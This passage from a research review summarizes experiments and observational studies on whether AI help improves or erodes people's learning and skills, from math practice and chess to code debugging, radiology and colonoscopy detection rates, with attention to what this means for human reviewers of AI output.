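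*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than the control group during practice but 17 percent lower on the exam. The 17 percent is relative to the control group's grade, so if the control group had averaged 30 points out of 100, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 25. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put the loss at 0.19 standard deviations, which means the middle GPT Base student would outscore about 42 percent of the control group.

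Because the control group had practiced without AI, the lower exam scores show a missed gain and not deskilling.

In the experiments mentioned earlier, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a loss after much less exposure, about ten minutes with an assistant. They recruited 1,222 American adults online and randomly gave some of them a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5. The chatbot already had the solution to each problem, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

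| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably larger than the true effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could reach three with the chatbot's answers. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers instead used a pretest that everyone took without AI, which excluded similar shares of both groups. The six-point gap in that experiment is more trustworthy, and at 0.20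 standard deviations it is about the same as the loss in Turkey.

Part of the gap may reflect willingness to try rather than ability, because people could skip problems and their pay didn't depend on right answers. In the second experiment, the AI group solved about 79 percent of the problems they attempted, and the control group solved about 83 percent. Skipping therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, but the rest could still partly reflect less effort on the problems people attempted.

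Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the chatbot. Those who mostly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76 percent. People who said they had not used the chatbot at all solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent in the control group, which had no chatbot. Having a chatbot without using it is unlikely to teach people more than not having one, so these people were probably more able or more motivated from the start. Similarly, those who mostly asked for answers may have done badly because they were less able or less motivated to begin with.

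A 12-week chess experiment avoided some of this difficulty by randomly deciding who could ask for help. It involved 216 chess club members with at least a year of training, about half of them 18 or younger, according to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. Everyone trained on an app that gave tips automatically at key moments. Some could also press a button at any time for more help, which the project's *Research platform overview* describes as revealing the solution.

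*How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers, reports that players without the AI help button improved by 64 percent and players with it by 30 percent. Players with the button also played 24 percent fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to games played, playing fewer games would only have lowered their improvement to about 49 percent, so the button probably also made each game less instructive.

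The harm seemed to come from asking for help with problems that were difficult but within the player's reach. Help with trivial problems, or with problems far beyond the player, made little difference. This pattern fits the assistance dilemma, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups because players chose when to ask for help. Over the 12 weeks, players went from asking about five times per game to eleven, even though many said that asking made training less rewarding. More skilled players were no better at resisting the help. Highly motivated players were also harmed, but less than others.

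All the players got automatic tips, so the experiment can't show whether they would have learned more without AI. It does suggest that the form of the help matters. The researchers recommend alerts that mark a decision as important without giving the move. A code checker could also flag a change for careful review and leave the reviewer to find out why.

### Help that guides or demonstrates

GPT Tutor, the version in the Turkish trial that gave hints, raised practice scores by 127 percent, far more than GPT Base did. On the exam, its users did about as well as the control group, who had practiced from the textbook. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that this was not a significant gain.

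Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) say in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that students may have lost interest once they realized GPT Tutor wouldn't give them answers. They tried to prevent this in a trial with more than 6,000 middle school students in Tennessee. Everyone spent a class period on NUMI, a math platform with videos, practice questions and worked solutions. A randomly chosen half also had an AI tutor. It could help them start a problem by asking them to choose between the correct first step and a plausible mistake. After an error, it walked them through the solution. Separately, a random half of all the students had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, so a student who only copied an answer would be stuck on the next question.

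A week later, the students took a short test without the tutor. Among those who had faced the three-in-a-row rule, 40.2 percent of the AI group correctly answered the question about the first exercise they had practiced, compared with 37.0 percent of the others. If the tutor had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 6 or 7 times in 100. The comparison also uses only one test question. Among students without the rule, the tutor made no clear difference.

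This is a demanding comparison, because the students without the AI tutor also got feedback and worked solutions. During practice under the three-in-a-row rule, the tutor raised students' chance of getting the next question right after a mistake by 8.5 percentage points, but they took almost three minutes longer to get back to a correct answer. Without AI, the rule raised the share of students who got three in a row right by 28.7 percentage points but did not improve scores a week later. A manager who certifies reviewers after a run of correct answers could likewise mistake that run for lasting skill.

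The clearest gains come from a tool that did nearly all the rewriting for people. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 2,238 people a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to navigate. People then rewrote a bad cover letter with an AI tool, rewrote it alone, or did not practice. The tool turned a wordy letter into a short one with its main points in a list. Afterward, everyone rewrote a different letter without AI.

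People who had practiced with the tool typed about a quarter as much as those who had practiced alone, but they wrote better letters on the test, by 0.38 standard deviations. A day later their advantage was 0.41. People who had practiced alone did no better than people who had not practiced, so the study compared the tool with practice that taught almost nothing.

The researchers therefore ran another experiment with a harder comparison, involving 2,997 people. Some revised their letters with the AI tool, while others got personal feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience. On the test without help, the AI group's main score was 0.20 standard deviations higher. That score may have favored the AI group, because it measured how closely a letter followed the five principles the tool was built to apply. When other people judged which applicants they would interview,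 the two groups did equally well.

In another experiment, people who only looked at a letter the AI had revised improved as much as people who practiced with the tool. The revised letter seems to have served as a worked example. People saw it just after a lesson on the principles it illustrated, and the test required those principles again. A finished letter also shows most of the choices behind it, but someone who asks a chatbot for 5/6 − 1/3 and copies down 1/2 doesn't see how to find a common denominator. An AI tool that shows a reviewer a corrected function beside the faulty one might teach her something, but one that only displays "approved" probably won't.

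### Help that people can use as they like

Outside an experiment, people usually decide for themselves whether an AI tool explains something or does it for them. Contractor and Reyes randomly allowed some of 211 undergraduates to use AI as they chose and forbade it to the rest. The students spent up to 35 minutes learning about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and writing an essay on it. About two-thirds of those allowed to use AI did so, most often to have a concept explained.

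Everyone took a test without AI immediately afterward, and students in the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the other group, which scored 56.3 percent. On a second test a week later, the AI group was 5.1 points ahead. Each gap equals 0.27 standard deviations on its test. More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, but the researchers estimate that this explains at most about a third of the group's lead on that test.

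Everyone had the same time limit, and students with AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. At home, they might have used the saved time to finish early. Contractor and Reyes therefore warn against concluding that AI will raise learning in general.

The researchers also read the chat logs and grouped students by how they used AI. About a third of the users had AI do the work, and about half worked with it. The table compares each group with students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

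| How students used AI | Essay quality, with AI | Essay quality, a week later without AI | Test score, same day | Test score, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI did the work | +0.54 | +0.02 | +0.33 | +0.19 |
| AI worked with the student | +0.05 | +0.22 | +0.44 | +0.29 |

Students who had AI do the work handed in much better essays, but that advantage was gone a week later. This part of the study is correlational because students chose how to use the tool, and all of the figures from a week later are too imprecise to rule out chance.

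In an experiment with 1,174 Argentine adults, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*) found that AI help neither harmed nor much improved people's later work without it. Participants used several documents to work out what had gone wrong in a business, then answered an email from an imaginary boss with an explanation and a proposed solution. Those randomly given an AI assistant wrote much better answers, especially if they had less education. Straight afterward, everyone answered questions about the case without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant did 0.17 standard deviations better than those who hadn't, while more educated people had a small gain that could be chance.

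But those questions were about the case people had just worked on. Someone can remember the assistant's diagnosis of one business without being able to diagnose the next. The result shows that people took in what the assistant told them, but it doesn't show whether they could solve new problems.

Contractor and Reyes compared their own results with 22 other estimates from 13 randomized experiments and calculated an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The losses often came from experiments in which AI could do the practice for the learner, while the gains often came from coaching tools. The average is of little use for choosing a tool because it combines such different kinds of help.

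### What a test straight afterward can show

Many of these tests took place within minutes of the help ending, so they are a good guide to what happens when a tool fails during the working day. A reviewer whose checker goes down has to review without it right away. Her difficulty might pass by the next morning, but that doesn't help the people who depend on the work she does that day.

An immediate test is much weaker evidence about lasting skill. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds may come to feel that ordinary effort takes too long. That feeling could last for months or wear off overnight. People in the control group have also just solved a series of problems alone, so they are warmed up. Both effects could make a temporary dip look like a lack of skill. To check for this, researchers could test the same people again after a few days and pay a random half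 of them for correct answers. An immediate test can also overestimate lasting skill, as it did for physical guidance in the joystick experiment described earlier.

Few studies of AI help have tested people later, and their results are also mixed. The gains in cover letters remained after a day, and about three-quarters of the percentage-point gain in Contractor and Reyes's experiment remained after a week. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study by Kazemitabaar and others in which people who had learned with AI did 0.41 standard deviations better at modifying code a week later. But in Barcaui's randomized trial with 120 undergraduates, *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, students who had studied with ChatGPT tended to remember less of the material weeks later, according to Dolan (2026) in *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests*.

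The longest record comes from an observational study described in The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. The study compared how students' results changed after they first used AI with the results of students who had not yet started. After six months, homework scores were 18 percent higher and students spent 45 minutes on an assignment instead of 64, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 percent. Entrance exam scores fell by 18 to 24 percent, though the full drop took about two years to appear.

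Students self-reported when they started using AI, and those who start may be changing in other ways, such as losing interest in school. If AI did cause the decline, a trial that ends after a week would miss most of it. Because these students were still learning the material, even a decline caused by AI would mainly reflect skills they never developed.

### Whether lost effort explains lost learning

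Many of these researchers think the losses occur because the tool replaces thinking that would have taught the user something. Most of the direct evidence for this explanation is correlational.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, came closest to an experimental test by making people give up points for help. They had 124 adults solve puzzles by putting six objects in an order that satisfied five rules. For the middle phase, they randomly assigned people to three groups. One group could give up a small fraction of a point for each object that a simulated AI placed correctly, another had to give up almost twice as much, and the third had no AI.

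In the final phase, when no one had AI help, the groups were equally accurate. But people who had been able to buy help at the low price took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 seconds for those who had been offered it at the higher price and 92 seconds for those who had never had AI.

To study effort, Wu and colleagues calculated each person's "solo share", the part of the time on a puzzle that came before the first request for help. Someone who works alone for 60 seconds, asks for help and finishes after 100 seconds has a solo share of 60 percent. They then estimated how much each person's ability, measured by accuracy and speed together, had changed:

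expected change = 0.67 − 0.53 × starting ability + 0.13 × solo share

Starting ability and solo share are both measured relative to the average person, so the expected improvement for someone average on both is 0.67. The minus sign means people who started out weaker improved more. People who spent more time working alone also improved more, though the plausible range for the solo share figure runs from almost zero to 0.25. The timing of requests seemed to matter more than their number, which was unrelated to improvement.

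This part is correlational, because people chose how long to work before asking for help. Someone who enjoys puzzles might both wait longer to ask and improve more.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied what people say to a chatbot while it helps them. In their main comparison, 111 people who were not skilled at the board game Othello played the end of a game with help from a chatbot that would give the best move on request. They then played two similar positions alone. Another 100 people played all three positions without help. In the first game, the chatbot group finished with an average of 27 of the 64 discs, and the other group finished with 22. The two groups did about equally well in the later games, although the chatbot group felt more successful.

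Among the chatbot's users, those who did better with it tended to do worse without it. The correlation was −0.31, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and −1 means they are reversed. Choosing people from this group for unaided work by their assisted scores would have been worse than choosing at random. By the researchers' cutoffs, 11 of the 29 people who did well with the chatbot also did well alone, compared with 45 of the 68 who did badly with it.

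How people used the chatbot may explain these results. In the chat logs, people who often asked for the next move did better in the assisted game but worse afterward, while people who explained their own thinking did no better with the chatbot but did better later. One player, who opened with "where?!" and then typed "now?" four times, won the assisted game with 33 discs and averaged 24 alone. Another, who asked whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones, lost badly with the chatbot, with 19 discs, and then averaged 36 alone.

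These are correlations too. Explaining their thinking may help people learn, or attentive players may just be more likely to do it. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for how well people played before the chatbot appeared, but their measures of early skill were weak. They propose an experiment to test whether encouraging people to explain their thinking helps them play better later.

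*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practice and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so the study looked for signs of it in their practice: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick retries after an error. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed this pattern more strongly improved less. A pattern one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to roughly 6 percent of the average gain.

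That held only for users Yao could not link to two international contests that ban AI. Among users who had reached those contests, the pattern had no significant link to rating gains. University contestants who started competing after AI coding tools became available did somewhat better in the contest itself if their practice had moved further toward the pattern, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

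Yao's explanation is that the contests' qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, filter out people who had AI solve their practice problems, leaving those who used it but still did the work. But the signs of AI use are ambiguous, since skilled programmers also solve more problems on the first attempt. And the website's own contests are unsupervised, so some ratings may reflect help from AI.

Even if Yao is right about the filter, the qualifying rounds may only pick out people who would have practiced seriously anyway, or people may practice more seriously because they know they will have to perform without AI. Yao's records can't distinguish between these explanations. If a company tests its reviewers without their checker, the tests would only identify good reviewers under the first explanation, but under the second, announcing the tests could help produce more good reviewers.

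## How well people find errors after AI help is taken away

A few experiments have come closer to what overseers do by having people practice with AI and then look for errors without it. Participants debugged programs, picked out fabricated news or diagnosed medical images. Programmers who had practiced with AI usually did worse alone than those who had practiced without it, but medical students who had read lung scans with AI did better. The kind of help each group got seems to explain much of this difference.

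### When AI writes the code

In the Anthropic trial described earlier, engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 50 percent on a quiz, compared with 67 percent for those who learned it without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, looked at how the two groups had worked. The library, Trio, helps Python programs do several things at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half of them had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write both programs in full, but it did not make them significantly faster.

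More than half of the 52 participants had been coding for at least seven years. At every level of experience, those without AI had higher average quiz scores, so general programming experience did not seem to make up for the missed practice with Trio.

The gap between engineers who had worked with AI and those who hadn't was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. Both groups had read plenty of code, but the engineers without AI had fixed more of it. The median engineer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median engineer with AI. Some of these errors could teach people how the Trio library works. For example, to make a program pause for a second, the programmer has to write `await trio.sleep(1)`. Without `await`, the line only creates an object that could make the program pause, and the programmer gets a warning and has to work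 out what it means.

Shen and Tamkin think that resolving errors during practice made the group without AI better at debugging. This fits the principle that practice helps most when the test calls for the same kind of thinking. But they had not planned in advance to compare question types, and they did not vary how many errors people met.

They also watched recordings of how engineers used the assistant, and found six patterns.

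| How engineers used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
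| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who had the AI do their checking scored lowest, even though they worked the longest. They may have asked for so much checking because they were already struggling. The two people with the highest scores also had the AI write their code, so what someone does with the code afterward may matter more than who wrote it. These results are only suggestive, because each group had so few people and everyone chose their own approach. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it, so typing it didn't seem to help.

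*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested whether making people explain AI-written code would leave them better able to repair it. "Epistemic debt" means the gap between how complex a program is and how well its programmer understands it. In the study, 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses had up to 90 minutes to build a web app for choosing university classes. One group of 26 worked without AI, and another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely. A third group used the same model but had to explain how its code worked before adding it to the app. A second AI model graded each explanation and asked guiding questions if the explanation was too shallow. People needed 2.4 attempts on average to pass.

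Sankaranarayanan then turned the AI off and put a fault into everyone's app. The app no longer waited for the server to confirm that a student had enrolled in a class, and no longer undid the enrollment if it failed, so a class could appear on the student's schedule and then vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it. Of the 26 who had worked without AI, 18 succeeded, compared with 16 of those who had explained the AI's code and only 6 of those who had used AI freely.

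The group without AI had an easier time searching for errors, because they had met only 42 percent of the app's requirements when time ran out and were looking through smaller programs that they had written themselves. The two AI groups are easier to compare, because their apps were about equally good. Explaining the code seems to have helped a great deal, though it added about 16 minutes of building time.

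It is less clear how far that benefit would carry over to other faults. Each time people wanted to add code, the program asked them to explain how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the information the app keeps track of. The fault was in a state update, so people had already practiced explaining the kind of code that later broke, typically for about 14 minutes in all. Sankaranarayanan also acknowledges that simply slowing people down may have helped. Because everyone knew that classes were vanishing, the test measured whether they could diagnose a fault, but not whether they would have noticed it.

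Sankaranarayanan calculates epistemic debt by subtracting a group's repair rate from its average app score, which gives 69 points for people who used AI freely and 28 for those who explained the code. This measure has the same weakness as Trattner's removal cost, since it rises whenever the AI gets better.

### When AI gives a verdict

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 adults who used a chatbot to check news headlines. In sessions at the start of the study and two and four weeks later, each person judged four headlines with pictures, two real and two fabricated. They then discussed each one with the chatbot, which searched the web and argued for the correct verdict. After revising their answers, they judged new items without the chatbot.

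People were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot's help. But when they judged new items alone straight afterward, they scored 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session.

Over the month, accuracy fell by about 26 points on fabricated news items and by about 3 points on real ones, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. This suggests that people had become worse at telling fake news from real news, at least at that point in the session. If they had only become more reluctant to call news fake, their accuracy on real items should have risen.

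The study can't show that the chatbot caused this, because it had no group that judged the same news on the same schedule without AI. People might have got worse anyway because they were bored by the third session, or tired by the last test in each session, which came after long conversations about four other items. The later fakes could also have been harder to spot, since the study drew on only 49 items. To separate the effect of the chatbot's advice from tiredness, a comparison group would also need a task as long as the conversations.

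Scores from the start of each session partly show whether the decline lasts, because people were fresh and had not used the chatbot for two weeks. These scores fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may or may not have been a lasting decline. Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot explains at least part of the steeper fall at the end of sessions.

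The study compares its result with the fall in doctors' unaided detection of colon growths after their clinics introduced AI. A safer conclusion is that a month of occasional conversations with a chatbot that had the right answers did not noticeably improve participants' own judgment. Eighteen of the 67 participants nonetheless became more confident that the chatbot was teaching them.

The chatbot explained its reasoning at length, so a lack of explanation can't be why people failed to improve. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) studied when people learn from explanations, using the nutrition experiments that Trattner cites. People saw two meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient such as fat. Each fact, such as avocados being high in fat, came up in three questions. The first measured what the person already knew, the second came with some form of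 help, and the third tested what they had learned.

The table shows how much people learned, as a share of how much they could have improved. For example, someone who went from 60 percent to 70 percent would score 0.25, because they gained 10 of a possible 40 points.

| AI help | Learning with AI | Learning when told only "right" or "wrong" | Learning when also given an explanation afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
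| Answer and explanation before deciding | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Answer and explanation after a first decision | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only, before deciding | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

The middle row is discouraging for companies that hope to protect reviewers' skills by having them record a verdict before they see the AI's. People in that experiment did this, yet they learned much more when they got the same explanations as feedback on their answers. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay closer attention to feedback on their own answer than to optional advice from an AI. They also told participants that the AI was usually but not always right, though it never made a mistake.

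People who got only an explanation had to use it to work out the answer. For example, if they read that avocados are high in fat, they still had to find the avocado and compare the meals. They learned about as much as people who got full feedback, although nobody told them whether they had chosen correctly. The researchers repeated the experiment with new participants and got the same pattern. But the test came within minutes and covered simple facts. People who enjoy effortful thinking also gained more than others.

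An AI tool that gives its answer may still teach people something if its explanation addresses the mistake they are likely to make. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for imaginary clients. One client, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists all the reasons pilates suits her. In a contrastive explanation, the user reads that many people would choose resistance training, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the popular choice with a model trained on answers from people who had no help.

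People who saw these contrastive explanations improved significantly more at choosing without the AI than people who saw ordinary explanations, and the two groups chose about equally well while they had the AI. People seemed to learn less from explanations that compared the AI's choice with a random alternative, but that difference could more easily be due to chance. Choosing an exercise themselves before seeing the explanation made no significant difference to how much people learned, although those who did felt less competent and less in control.

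A code checker could do something similar with the leave program described earlier. It might report that many reviewers would approve the line because it works for meetings, then explain that it fails for leave because leave covers whole days. But Buçinca and colleagues' AI was right only 71 percent of the time, and when it was wrong it recommended the popular mistake. A checker with the same flaw could give reviewers an argument for a misconception they already had. The experiment also covered only short-term learning.

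### When AI marks up an image

The most encouraging results come from medicine. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital with students who were new to reading scans. After a lecture and a 25-minute workshop, each student looked at 30 CT scans, half of which showed lung cancer, and judged whether each one did. The AI outlined the suspicious spot, listed its features and estimated the probability of cancer. Its estimates pointed to the right answer on 25 of the 30 scans.

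In the second experiment, with 240 students, one group had AI help for the first 15 scans and judged the other 15 alone. They got 88 percent of the unaided scans right, compared with 78 percent for students who had never had AI help. They also caught 10 percentage points more of the cancers, so their false-alarm rate must have been about 10 points lower. This means they had become better at telling cancers from harmless spots, not just more willing to report cancer.

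Another group in the same experiment saw the AI's outlines and probabilities only during the workshop and then judged every scan alone. They were right on 82 percent of the last 15 scans, so even brief exposure to the AI's estimates seems to have helped.

Students who had AI for the first 15 scans may also have been less tired when they reached the rest. He and colleagues would have needed to retest them on another day to rule this out. If the gain is real, it is evidence against the idea that working with an AI tool always leaves people weaker.

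Their first experiment varied whether 336 students had AI in the workshop, while judging the scans, or both. The results show how an average can hide a change that matters to patients. The false-alarm rates in the table can be calculated from the other two results because half of the scans showed cancer.

| AI in the workshop | AI while judging scans | Accuracy | Cancers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
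| No | No | 68% | 79% | 43% |
| Yes | No | 71% | 74% | 32% |
| No | Yes | 75% | 70% | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | 84% | 22% |

When judging scans without AI, students who had used it only in the workshop were slightly more accurate than students who never had it. But they caught about 5 percentage points fewer of the cancers, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They were a little better at telling scans with cancer from those without (d′ of about 1.11, compared with 0.98), but less ready to report cancer. If their lower detection rate is real, a hospital would want these students to report weaker suspicions before relying on them.

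The share of cancers caught was 9 percentage points lower among students who had AI only while judging scans than among students without it. This result shows that an aid can raise a person's overall accuracy even as they miss more of the serious cases. It doesn't measure unaided skill, because the students still had the AI.

Hospitals often ask for a second or third opinion, which helps less if everyone makes the same mistakes. In a simulation by He and colleagues, committees of three students decided by majority vote on the last 15 scans of the second experiment. Committees whose members had used AI on the first 15 scans were right 93 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for committees whose members never had AI. The students' errors also overlapped somewhat less if they had used AI.

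Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education*, tested AI as a training aid over a longer period. Twelve trainees and 12 junior radiologists learned to find cleft lips and palates in fetal ultrasound images. In each of four rounds, they studied 20 cases and then took an exam of 300 cases without AI. During training, everyone saw the correct diagnoses, and half also saw the AI's diagnosis, labels for the views and boxes around the important structures.

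Each exam included 100 cases that participants had not seen before. Zhang and colleagues reported results for two experience levels, trainees and junior radiologists, each with six people trained with AI and six trained without it. At one level, the AI group averaged 97.1 percent on the new cases and the other group 95.8 percent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. At the other level, the scores were 90.9 and 89.5 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers contradict themselves about which level was which, so it is unclear whether the trainees or the junior radiologists benefited.

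The AI groups' material resembled annotated worked examples with an answer key. An expert could have drawn the same boxes by hand, although specialists in this rare condition are scarce. The pilot therefore supports using AI to prepare training material. It does not support the idea that doctors will learn the same skill by using an AI tool in ordinary work, where they may not find out the correct diagnosis for months.

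*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight radiology residents who scored lung damage from COVID-19 on a scale from 0 to 18. They scored 50 chest X-rays without AI, 50 with AI on request and 50 with the AI's score always on the screen. They made smaller errors with AI. But the researchers did not test them again after taking it away, so despite the paper's title, the results can't show whether the residents gained or lost any skill.

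These results do bear on what happens when the AI is available but wrong. When the AI's score was off by two to three points, the residents' errors grew as the AI's did. When it was off by more than three, their errors leveled off at a little under three points on average. The residents seem to have resisted the AI's worst mistakes better than its moderate ones. But some X-rays may be hard for both people and AI, so their errors could rise together even if nobody followed the AI's advice.

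### Why programmers lost and scan readers gained

The programmers who used AI freely could get a working program without understanding it. The medical students still had to decide what each scan showed, and in the first of He and colleagues' experiments, students with AI disagreed with about two-thirds of its wrong predictions. The school mathematics experiment in Turkey is consistent with this explanation, since students there did worse afterwards if the AI had given them answers but not if it had given them hints.

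The nutrition experiments showed that making a judgment first is not enough for people to learn. They seem to learn when they have to use the information they are given to reach their decision. A reviewer who types "looks fine" and then reads the checker's report could skip that reasoning. If the checker told her only that leave covers whole days, she would have to work out what that means for the code.

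The two kinds of task also differ in how people find out that they are wrong. When a programmer makes a mistake, the computer often displays an error message within seconds. If an AI tool writes working code for her, she doesn't make the mistake or learn from it. A student who misreads a scan sees no error message, so an AI estimate that is right five times out of six gives her information she would otherwise lack. AI may therefore have removed feedback from the programmers' practice and added it to the medical students'. This is only an inference from comparing separate experiments, but researchers could test it by giving one group of programmers an assistant that offers no help until they have run their code and tried to fix it.

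The nutrition assistant was always right, but people learned little from it when it gave them the answer. An aid that is often right can also pass on its bias. The students in He and colleagues' study may have learned from the AI to be more cautious about reporting cancer, which could explain why some of them caught fewer cancers on their own.

The scan readers also had the advantage of being tested on what they had practiced, which was deciding whether a scan showed cancer. The programmers who had AI write their code practiced asking for programs, but they were tested on explaining or repairing them. They might have done better on a test of describing what a program should do, although that skill would matter less to an overseer.

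The image and news tests were closer to a reviewer's job in one respect, because they mixed sound and faulty items without labels. But half the scans showed cancer and half the news was fabricated. A reviewer may see dozens of sound changes for every faulty one, and none of these experiments tested whether practice with AI affects how well people stay alert for errors that rare.

Most of the tests also took place within minutes of practice. Only Rani and colleagues tested people weeks after they had last used the AI, and their study had no comparison group. Nobody retested the medical students, so their 10-point advantage may have disappeared by the following month.

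## What happens to experienced professionals who work with an aid

Most of the people in the experiments so far were learning something new, so AI could stop them from acquiring a skill, but they had little existing skill to lose. An experienced overseer already knows how to find errors, but might lose that ability after months or years of working with an aid. The best evidence on this comes from doctors who search the colon for growths, and there is a little more from airline pilots and accountants.

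### Which skills fade without use

People get worse at skills they stop using. According to Gan and Gan, a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and others found that people lose skill at mental tasks and tasks demanding accuracy faster than at physical ones. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) draw on the same line of research, including work by Ackerman and Tatel, in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*. Checking AI output is a mental task that demands accuracy, so skill at it should fade relatively quickly without practice.

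A reviewer who uses an AI checker still reviews, but Macnamara and colleagues argue that people can fall out of practice at one part of a task while they carry on with the rest. For example, a radiologist whose AI tool highlights abnormalities still reads scans every day but gets less practice at spotting faint abnormalities and telling similar ones apart.

Macnamara and colleagues predicted in 2024 that AI assistants would cause more skill loss than older automation did. An autopilot follows fixed rules and typically hands control back to the pilot when conditions fall outside its limits. An AI assistant recognizes patterns and suggests what to do, which experts used to do for themselves. When they made the prediction, Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

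Macnamara and colleagues also suggest, as a question for research rather than a finding, that experts may not notice the loss. A pilot who hasn't flown for two years knows she is out of practice, but a surgeon who operates successfully every week with an AI assistant may never ask how well she would choose a technique or find her way around the patient's anatomy without it. Many professionals do worry about the general risk, though someone who worries about the profession can still overestimate what she could do alone. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77 percent of US physicians and 70 percent of nurses were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

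### Nineteen doctors in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the colon and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well doctors do this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop colon cancer later. AI tools can analyze the video as the doctor works and mark suspected growths on the screen.

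Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool in late 2021. Because the clinics were in a trial, their equipment automatically switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the tool arrived, so the doctors had time to get used to it.

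The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Before they started using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterward, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined on days without AI, or 22.4 percent. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

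The doctors searched without help for something most patients didn't have, which is much closer to an overseer's work than a quiz or a math test is. But nobody knows how many adenomas they missed, so the detection rate isn't a hit rate. The rate also leaves out false alarms, because removing a harmless growth doesn't count toward it. Budzyń and colleagues therefore couldn't calculate d′ or tell whether the doctors had become worse at recognizing adenomas or less willing to act on a suspicion.

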